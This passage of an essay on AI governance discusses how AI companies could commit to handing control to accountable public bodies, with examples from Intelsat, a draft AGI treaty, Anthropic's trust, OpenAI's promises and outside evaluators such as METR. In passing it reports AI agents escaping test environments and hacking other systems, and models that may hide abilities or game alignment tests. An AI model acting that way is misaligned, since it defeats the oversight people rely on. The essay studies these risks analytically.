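| 2 | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 22.0 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 26.2 | 28.6 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 37.1 | 7.4 |

A steward's promise to hand over all its power in year 3 is credible, but the same promise for year 5 is not. The staged transfer is credible throughout because the steward has less power left to keep each year. So a steward needs to commit to transferring some real power early, while its promise is still credible, as Italy did when it let Somalis elect a legislature four years before independence.

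This works only if people treat refusing one step as seriously as refusing the whole handover. If the penalty shrinks in proportion to the control left to hand over, the steward will stop in year 4, just as it would have refused a single handover that year. It would at least have given up three fifths of its control by then, and the recipient could use that share to press for the rest.

Someone other than the steward must also be able to impose the penalty, because a company that promises to fine itself can waive the fine. Outsiders might hold a vote on the board, a key the models need to run, or a contract that a court will enforce. They must be able to use that power in practice, because it is a weak threat if using it would ruin them along with the steward.

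A steward's handover promise needs a stated date or event, because nobody can impose a penalty until it is clear that the steward has broken the promise. If the promise depends on an event, the steward must not be able to redefine that event, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft could redefine the one in their AGI clause.

The promise also needs a named recipient that already exists. A steward that promises to hand control to "humanity" can accept the duty and still object to every institution that claims to represent humanity. An existing recipient can demand the transfer and prepare for it. The transfer counts as a handover only if the recipient is also accountable to the people affected.

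These requirements could bind the steward to do harm if a faction captured the recipient before the handover. An outside body with the power to grant a short delay would reduce that risk, but if the steward could grant itself the delay, the commitment would constrain it very little.

### Intelsat's interim agreement

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, is an unusually close precedent. The United States ran it under an interim agreement, promised to renegotiate, and then gave up its majority.

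In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company that would work with other countries to set up a global satellite communications system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, explains that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They instead negotiated for the best terms they could get, and governments signed the first agreements in August 1964.

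Votes depended on expected use of the system, measured mostly by international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60% of the votes, and other rules kept its share at or above 50.5% however many countries joined, so it could block any decision. On fourteen important matters, such as budgets and the type of satellite, it also needed 12.5 percentage points of support from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell after sixty days to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. Comsat managed the system.

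The promise to renegotiate was largely a concession to Europe. It appears in Article IX of the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the British government's printing of the 1964 treaty. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the members were to aim to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970.

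These dates set a schedule for the talks but did not guarantee a result. The committee could even recommend making the interim arrangements permanent. The treaty required only that every member have "an opportunity of contributing to the determination of general policy". It also kept the interim terms in force until new ones replaced them, so if the talks failed, the United States would keep its majority and Comsat would keep its role.

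### The talks and the transfer

The United States initially intended to give up little. According to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American position paper, its proposals of October 1967 included an annual assembly "of generally low key importance" and kept Comsat as manager, at least for the time being.

The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened in February 1969, both on time. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who later chaired the American delegation, recalled that its first chairman, Leonard Marks, had hoped to finish in a single session. The conference took 27 months. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and the delegates settled the remaining points in May 1971. The new agreements took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned.

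The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped each member's share of the board's votes at 40%, however much it used the system. Important decisions needed either two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three of the governors. With 40%, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority, but nearly all the other governors together could now overrule it.

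Comsat's management contract was to end in February 1979, six years after the treaty took effect. Until then, the treaty let Intelsat's secretary general send staff to observe Comsat's major contract negotiations, but not to take part in them. It required an international director general to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat from then on. It gave the board four years to recommend a permanent structure and the assembly five years to adopt one. Intelsat took over management on schedule in 1979.

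Intelsat was therefore slow to agree on a handover but carried it out on time. The 1964 promise, which had no named recipient or agreed outcome, ran three years late. The parties kept the 1971 promise, which specified both, along with a date and intermediate steps.

### Why the United States gave way

The United States expected its position to weaken anyway. Forethought reports that all sides thought its technological lead would shrink, and that American negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible while they still had that lead. They cared most about early decisions, particularly the choice of satellite, and were willing to give up later influence in return for control over these. Washburn said that Comsat's managers likewise knew other countries' use would grow faster than American use, so Comsat's share would fall whatever it signed. Membership was also growing, from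 69 countries at the start of the talks to 79 by the end.

It also needed those countries, because a global system required stations on their soil and radio frequencies allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. The United States had chosen a shared system partly to win friends in the Cold War, and refusing to share power in it would have defeated that purpose. Any member could leave on three months' notice.

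The American government also did not bear all the losses itself, since Comsat had to give up managing the system. Washburn recalled that the company's chairman seemed to take the outcome as "some kind of a personal defeat". Washburn had led the talks and was proud of the result, so he may have made the concessions sound smoother than they were, but he had no obvious reason to invent this detail.

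The United States still had plenty of bargaining power because Europe had no launcher of its own for such satellites. In January 1971, Under Secretary of State Johnson wrote to Comsat's president that the United States would promise to launch a European regional satellite only if two thirds of Intelsat's assembly approved it (*Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*). He thought such a vote very unlikely if the United States opposed it. Pressure from the other members therefore doesn't fully explain the change. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, attributes the organisation's structure to the interplay of technology and politics, which seems right.

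### Whether those reasons would hold for AI

In the calculation above, a steward breaks its promise because control becomes more valuable. In 1969, by contrast, the United States' majority was becoming less valuable to keep. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its dominance in AI grows. That dominance could well grow, because AI now does part of the work of building its successors, so whoever has the best models may improve them fastest.

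On the other hand, stewards that cite race pressure as a reason not to share control are saying that their lead is fragile, so they can't consistently expect it to last. A steward that believes its lead is fragile has the same reason the United States had in 1969 to accept a guaranteed share of control now, before it loses that lead.

The United States needed allies for Intelsat, and Forethought points out that it depends on other countries even more for AI, since it relies on a Taiwanese company to make advanced chips and a Dutch one to make the machines that produce them. It would depend on them less once it had enough chips, or a domestic industry to make them. But Intelsat's members could refuse to host a station in any year, so they kept their bargaining power after the system was running.

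Competition with China could give the United States a reason to court friendly governments, as competition with the Soviet Union did. But AI matters far more to armed forces than Intelsat's civilian satellites did, which makes sharing control of it harder.

In the Intelsat talks, a government could give away a company's role, but a private steward such as an AI company would have to give up its own role if it promised to hand over control. It would also have no foreign policy gains to make up for the loss.

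### A draft treaty for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty modelled on Intelsat. He presents it as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong. A group of democratic countries would develop AGI together under interim terms. Definitive arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

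The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other founding members would together own 15%. A further 10% would go to countries that kept the rules, and countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would have votes in proportion to their shares, and companies would have none. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and, in MacAskill's summary of the plan, the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

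The additional condition, that the founding members consent, matters more than it seems to. If companies bought all of the 23%, the countries would own 77%, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of the countries' share. If votes were counted on this basis, the United States would have two thirds by itself, and only the founding members' consent would restrain it. The draft treaty text at the end of the paper leaves that condition out.

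The draft sets both a triggering event and a backstop date, which is better than most promises about AI. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI. MacAskill doesn't say who would appoint the committee, and its appointment isn't on his list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably choose it by simple majority. A committee friendly to the United States could delay the five-year deadline by ruling that the project hadn't yet reached AGI, but not beyond 2045.

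The draft is weakest on the recipient of the handover. It does not describe the definitive arrangements or specify what happens if the parties can't agree on them. Intelsat had the same gap in 1964, but its members negotiated while the leader's advantage was shrinking. Here the parties might still be negotiating up to five years after the project had built a system that could do almost any job more cheaply than people can. If the United States controlled most of the system's use during those years, it would probably end them in a far stronger position than it began.

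MacAskill proposes safeguards against this danger that are stronger than anything in Intelsat. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them without the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These measures would give other members the power of enforcement before anyone builds AGI.

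They are better suited to stopping an open seizure than a slow refusal. If American troops occupied the data centres, an ally might well use the switch, but it is hard to imagine Canada shutting down the most valuable system in the world because a conference had dragged on for another year. An automatic change in voting shares would help more against delay. The treaty could state that the American share of the votes falls to 40% on a certain date unless two thirds of the founding members agree otherwise. The United States would then lose its majority by delaying, whereas under the 1964 agreement delay preserved it. However, the United States would be less likely to sign such a treaty.

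### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has already transferred some formal power on a schedule. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it a special class of stock. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this stock lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of the company's directors. The plan was for them to elect a majority within four years. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whose lack of financial interest in the company lets them weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders.

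By October 2026 the Trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, reports that one of its seats was empty. That left the Trust's three directors and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. The chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would decide if the board split evenly along these lines. The Trust could end this by filling the seat. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) adds that the Trust can stop some of the company's decisions.

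The November share sale gave the founders a separate power. Seven of them, including Amodei, jointly own a single special share with 50.1% of the votes, according to the company filing cited in *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). This majority applies to general shareholder matters, while the Trust still elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The arrangement protects the company's mission from impatient investors. It also gave the founders a guaranteed majority of the shareholder vote in the same year that they were calling for outside checks on companies like theirs.

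The Trust does well as a commitment. Its powers grew in stages, starting when Anthropic was much smaller, and the recipient of those powers already existed. Anthropic could have found reasons to stop the transfer as its value rose but did not, which is evidence that a company can keep a staged promise.

Enforcement is harder to assess because the agreement that governs the Trust is not public. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it said a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. According to loops, the company's charter contains no such mechanism, so it is presumably in the unpublished agreement. If the founders' new votes count toward that majority, investors can't weaken the Trust without the founders, but the two groups together might be able to. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026)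 expected the share sale to put growing pressure on the structure. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly".

The more basic problem is that the trustees choose their own successors. They may be wise and independent, but the people whom Anthropic's models affect can't appoint them, remove them or read their terms of reference. In this they resemble Kant's well-meaning monarch, who also governs in the interests of people who have no say. The Trust is a check on Anthropic's management and could one day order a handover to a public body, but it isn't a public body itself.

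### OpenAI's promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If every leading company made and kept this promise, they would all end up helping the leader, which would remove most of the pressure to cut corners near the end of the race. But the promise names no recipient, and OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is value-aligned and how likely it is to succeed. It would have to make that judgement just when a rival was about to win and OpenAI's investors had most to lose. If it found the rival not quite careful enough, it could decline to help without breaking any rule. OpenAI has never announced that another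 project met the condition, though it now has competitors at least as close to AGI as it is. Even if it kept the promise, control would pass to another company, so the public would gain no vote.

Sam Altman went further in speech. In 2016 he told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, he said that nobody should trust any one person with this technology and that it was important that the board could fire him. He added that the board needed to be "democratized to all of humanity" over time, but gave no date or method.

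The board did fire Altman that November. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was chief executive again. Three of the four directors who removed him left the board. Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish the power people hold by law from the power they hold in fact, through money, numbers or organisation. OpenAI's board had only legal power. The directors may have been wrong to dismiss Altman, since they explained their reasons badly, but the episode shows that a right to overrule a steward can fail when employees and investors side with the steward. Anthropic's Trust could face the same difficulty if its directors opposed the founders.

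OpenAI did experiment with public participation. In 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 for democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow, but said the results would not bind it. When it reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the new company. But the foundation's directors choose their own successors, so ten years after Altman's first remark, the public still elects none of the people who run OpenAI.

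| Commitment | Recipient | Date or event | Enforcement by others | Early steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | None named | Dates for talks only | Members could leave | A limited say for allies |
| Intelsat, 1971 | Intelsat's own executive | February 1979 | A board that could outvote the United States | Director general by the end of 1976 |
| Draft AGI treaty | None described | Five years after AGI, or 2045 | Switches and divided weights | Shared votes and data centres |
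| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Trust, which the public does not elect | Majority of the board within four years | Special stock, under partly secret terms | Board seats in stages |
| OpenAI Charter | An unnamed rival | OpenAI's own judgement | None | None |
| Altman's remarks | "All of humanity" | None | None | Non-binding experiments |

### Promising before anyone has won

While a steward is still unsure of winning, it may have a reason to accept a commitment that meets all these requirements. Suppose three companies compete for lasting control of the strongest AI, which is worth 90 to the winner and nothing to the others. If they bind themselves to a shared public arrangement, each gets something worth 40. A company that thinks it has a one in three chance of winning expects 30 from the race, so it should sign. Once a company has won, signing would mean giving up 90 to get 40, so it would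 refuse.

The companies could therefore reach this agreement early but not late. Even early, it may fail because founders tend to be confident. If each company puts its own chance of winning at one half, each expects 45 from racing and none will sign, although their chances can't add up to more than one. Investors who own shares in several of the companies might judge the odds more realistically. A government that doesn't know which country will lead in ten years has a similar reason to commit now, but only until it finds out.

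## Who outside the steward could judge

Even if a steward makes a commitment in time, someone has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, whether the recipient is ready and whether the steward may have more time. A steward that decides these questions itself is a judge in its own cause, as Kant's ruler was. Hired evaluators, regulators, courts, international panels or citizens' assemblies could decide them instead. Useful points of comparison are whether they depend on the steward for money or access, what they can see, whether they can stop or compel anything, and whom they answer to.

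### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on the danger that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend, writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were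 not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If the risk is low because the models are limited, the finding will stop being reassuring as they improve. It also gives little support to the claim that Anthropic is an unusually safe custodian, since models too weak to cause a catastrophe would be fairly safe with another careful custodian too.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. To its credit, it did neither, but readers had to rely on its restraint.

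Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in mid-October that METR's researchers could now use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. This access let the researchers see far more, but it did not give the public the same view. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence.

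One figure shows how much this can matter. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

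The public wording may have been accurate, but a difference that small can decide whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes. The same company measured the speed-up, described the result to the public and revised the threshold.

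Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and suspects an attempt to evade oversight. That suspicion seems too strong, given how critical METR's reviews have been. But Gyges is right about authority, since METR twice found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and couldn't require better.

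### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who can explain what it is looking at. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired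 all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the people it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good reason to fire someone who leaks secrets, even to a respectable evaluator. But if the company alone decides afterwards what counted as a leak, other employees will probably tell evaluators less. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the researchers' concern that the communications about their firing had already made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

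The company and the evaluator could reduce the problem with a contract that specifies in advance what staff may disclose and sends disputes to someone outside the company. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's own oversight bodies, such as its Safety and Security Committee.

### The European Commission

A regulator can judge a steward without being invited. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Some companies might accept such a fine as a cost of business, so the power to take a model off the market probably matters more.

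The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

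The planned investigations concern incidents that the companies disclosed themselves, so they won't show whether the Commission could have discovered those incidents on its own. They also come about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is slow by the industry's standards.

A more serious gap is that the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission has the least authority over models that companies keep for internal use, which may be their strongest.

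The Commission also can't rule that a handover is due, because the Act doesn't require anyone to share control. Legislators could add such a requirement and let the Commission judge it. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, which can dismiss it, and to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel a fine. People in Kenya or Brazil who use the same models have no say in either.

### Courts, panels and assemblies

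Courts are more independent of a steward than METR is. They can order the steward to produce documents and punish it for refusing. But they can't act until someone brings a case, and a promise to benefit humanity rarely gives any particular person a right to sue.

Public officials can sometimes act where private people can't. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025 because a charity controlled the company. They obtained terms that let the Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release. The committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation, so this is still an internal check, but OpenAI would have struggled to reorganise without satisfying the officials. Courts seem better suited to hearing appeals about a handover than to making the technical judgement.

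The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, represents more of the people affected. In a September brief on the OpenAI incident, quoted by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel warned that stopping this incident is no assurance that people can control more capable systems. The panel can't order a company to do anything or inspect it without permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency can send inspectors to nuclear sites under treaties and report a country to the Security Council, but states would have to agree to an equivalent for AI.

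A citizens' assembly consists of people chosen by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. Its members can't easily judge whether a model is hiding an ability. They are better placed to say how much risk people should accept from a transfer, and how much from leaving a company in charge, since expertise in AI isn't enough to answer that question.

An assembly's influence depends on what the government promises beforehand. British Columbia told its 2004 assembly on electoral reform that any new system it recommended would go to a referendum. In the 2005 referendum, 57.7% voted for the change, just short of the required 60%. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–20 climate assembly "without filter", but rejected some and let parliament weaken others.

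| Judge | Dependence on the steward | What it can see | What it can stop or compel | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired evaluator, such as METR | Access, and in some cases money | What the company agrees to show | Nothing | Its own board and funders |
| Regulator, such as the European Commission | Some, for expertise | Documents and models it can demand | Sales in its territory | A parliament and the courts |
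| Court | Little | Evidence that bears on a case | Whatever existing law requires | Higher courts |
| UN scientific panel | Access to unpublished evidence | Public evidence and what companies volunteer | Nothing | The UN General Assembly |
| Citizens' assembly | None, if public money pays for it | What witnesses present | Nothing, unless a law gives its findings effect | No one who can remove it |

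### A checkable reason for waiting

Whichever body judges, it needs a claim that it can test. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any company asked who controls its AI should have to give an answer with four elements:

- a named person who made the decision and can be asked about it later
- a date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so
- a number that somebody else can measure
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that nobody has

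They would publish any response that lacks one of these as a non-answer, with the company's name on it.

The test was not written for claims that a handover is premature, but it works well for them. "Public institutions are not ready" contains none of the test's four elements. Suppose instead that a company acting as steward names the executive who decided in March not to let a national agency block its releases, and says the decision lapses the following March. The company reports that the agency has 12 of the 40 examiners it needs and found five of ten faults that testers had planted in a model. It adds that in January the agency ordered a practice halt to a training run, and the company complied within six hours.

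Outsiders could check every part of that answer. They could also dispute whether the agency needs 40 examiners, or ask what the steward has done to help train the remaining 28. The practice halt is especially useful because it gives the agency a little of the authority it is preparing to exercise.

The test doesn't show that waiting is justified, though. A steward could admit every year that no outsider had ever stopped it and still pass. It could also give complete answers for twenty years without handing anything over. The test makes a reason for delay checkable, but ending the delay still requires a backstop date or a limit on extensions.

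The paper also asks companies to publish how long each model takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and one team needs six months to review each. After two years the company has built six models and the team has checked four, so the backlog grows by one model a year. A steward could then truthfully say that its overseers were behind, although its own pace had caused the backlog. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that the comparison is only a warning sign, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it is.

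Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, as they disclose, so they may overrate record-keeping.

### Whether outsiders know enough

One objection to outside judges is that a company knows far more about its models than they do, but this is partly because the company controls the evidence. METR, for example, needed the private report to learn how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

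A judge also doesn't need to know how to train a model. Judges decide cases about surgery by hearing surgeons testify for both sides, and deciding whether an agency has 40 trained examiners requires even less expertise.

Some of the ignorance is harder to remove. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught a model to game them. But the company faces this problem too. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

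An outsider who knows less may still judge better than a biased steward. Suppose a review takes place every six months. Once a handover is due, a steward judging itself admits this at one review in ten, so the admission takes five years on average. An outsider is right three times in four, whether or not a handover is due. It recognises a due handover after eight months on average. But when no handover is due, it wrongly orders one after two years on average.

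If the law requires the same finding twice in a row, the outsider takes about 19 months to recognise that a handover is due and, on average, orders a premature one only after ten years. Requiring two findings is slower than acting on one, but makes premature orders much rarer and is still far quicker than leaving the decision to the steward. This depends on the outsider's errors being independent. If a model hides the same ability at every review, repeating the review won't help much.

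### Judges who stall or take the steward's side

The other main objection is that an outside judge may be no better than the steward. The judge may also put off an awkward decision indefinitely, or come to share the company's view.

Both happen in other industries. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the collapse in 2023. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Enron's accounts were signed by an auditor it paid millions.

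If the steward's control ends on a set date unless the judge extends it, the judge's indecision no longer helps the steward. One short emergency extension might be sensible, so that an illness or a computer failure doesn't cause an accidental handover.

Capture is harder to prevent, because a captured judge will grant the extension. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest paying supervisors from a pooled fund, so that no laboratory pays the people who inspect it, and requiring supervisors to wait before taking a job with a laboratory. They also suggest recording and reviewing supervisors' decisions not to act. For the separate body that would judge companies' answers, they propose fixed three-year terms and a 20% limit on any one contributor's share of its funding.

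A company can also influence its judge by helping to write the law. In October a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. He quotes Nathan Calvin, who complained that the bill set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. His November proposals would leave states free to go further in most areas, which suggests that public criticism had some effect.

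No arrangement removes the problem completely, since somebody has to watch the judge as well. Kant thought a chain of overseers must end with people nobody can coerce, but oversight can instead be divided among several bodies. An evaluator could report the facts, a regulator could decide on the extension, a court could hear appeals, and a citizens' assembly could periodically review how much risk the regulator accepts. A steward would find it harder to capture all of these bodies than one, although they might share blind spots.

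### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A steward can win by withholding information if critics must show that a handover is safe, but it will always lose if it must show that no recipient could ever manage its models badly.

It seems fairer for each side to bear the burden of proof for what it knows and controls. The steward should have to show that a particular transfer to a particular recipient would defeat the transfer's own purpose. It should also have to show what it has done to prepare since the last extension. The recipient should have to show that it has the staff, procedures and security for the decisions it would take over. Neither should have to prove that nothing will go wrong.

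The steward should bear the burden of proof for extending its control, because it benefits from the delay and holds most of the evidence. This also fits Kant's permissive law, under which the ruler has to show that the conditions for waiting still hold. If the steward fails to show this, it should share its reversible decisions, such as whether to postpone a release. Moving the weights to another institution is harder to undo, so a judge could reasonably allow more time before requiring it.

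The steward should make its case in public each time. The judge could publish the new reasons next to the old ones and say which had changed. If a steward said two years ago that the agency lacked examiners and now says it lacks experience, people could ask why the steward hadn't let the examiners make any decisions in the meantime.

Abiri argues that people affected by AI need an impartial second look, with published timelines, access for reviewers and remedies that can correct the rules as well as individual outcomes. A right to challenge an extension would serve this purpose. People other than the steward and the intended recipient would have to hold that right too, because those two might both find it convenient to wait.

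Some evidence will have to stay secret because publishing it could help thieves or speed up rivals. The judge should still see that evidence and should tell the public, as METR did, how much the conclusion depends on it. An extension that rests mainly on secret evidence could also be shorter than one the public can check, to give stewards a reason to disclose more.
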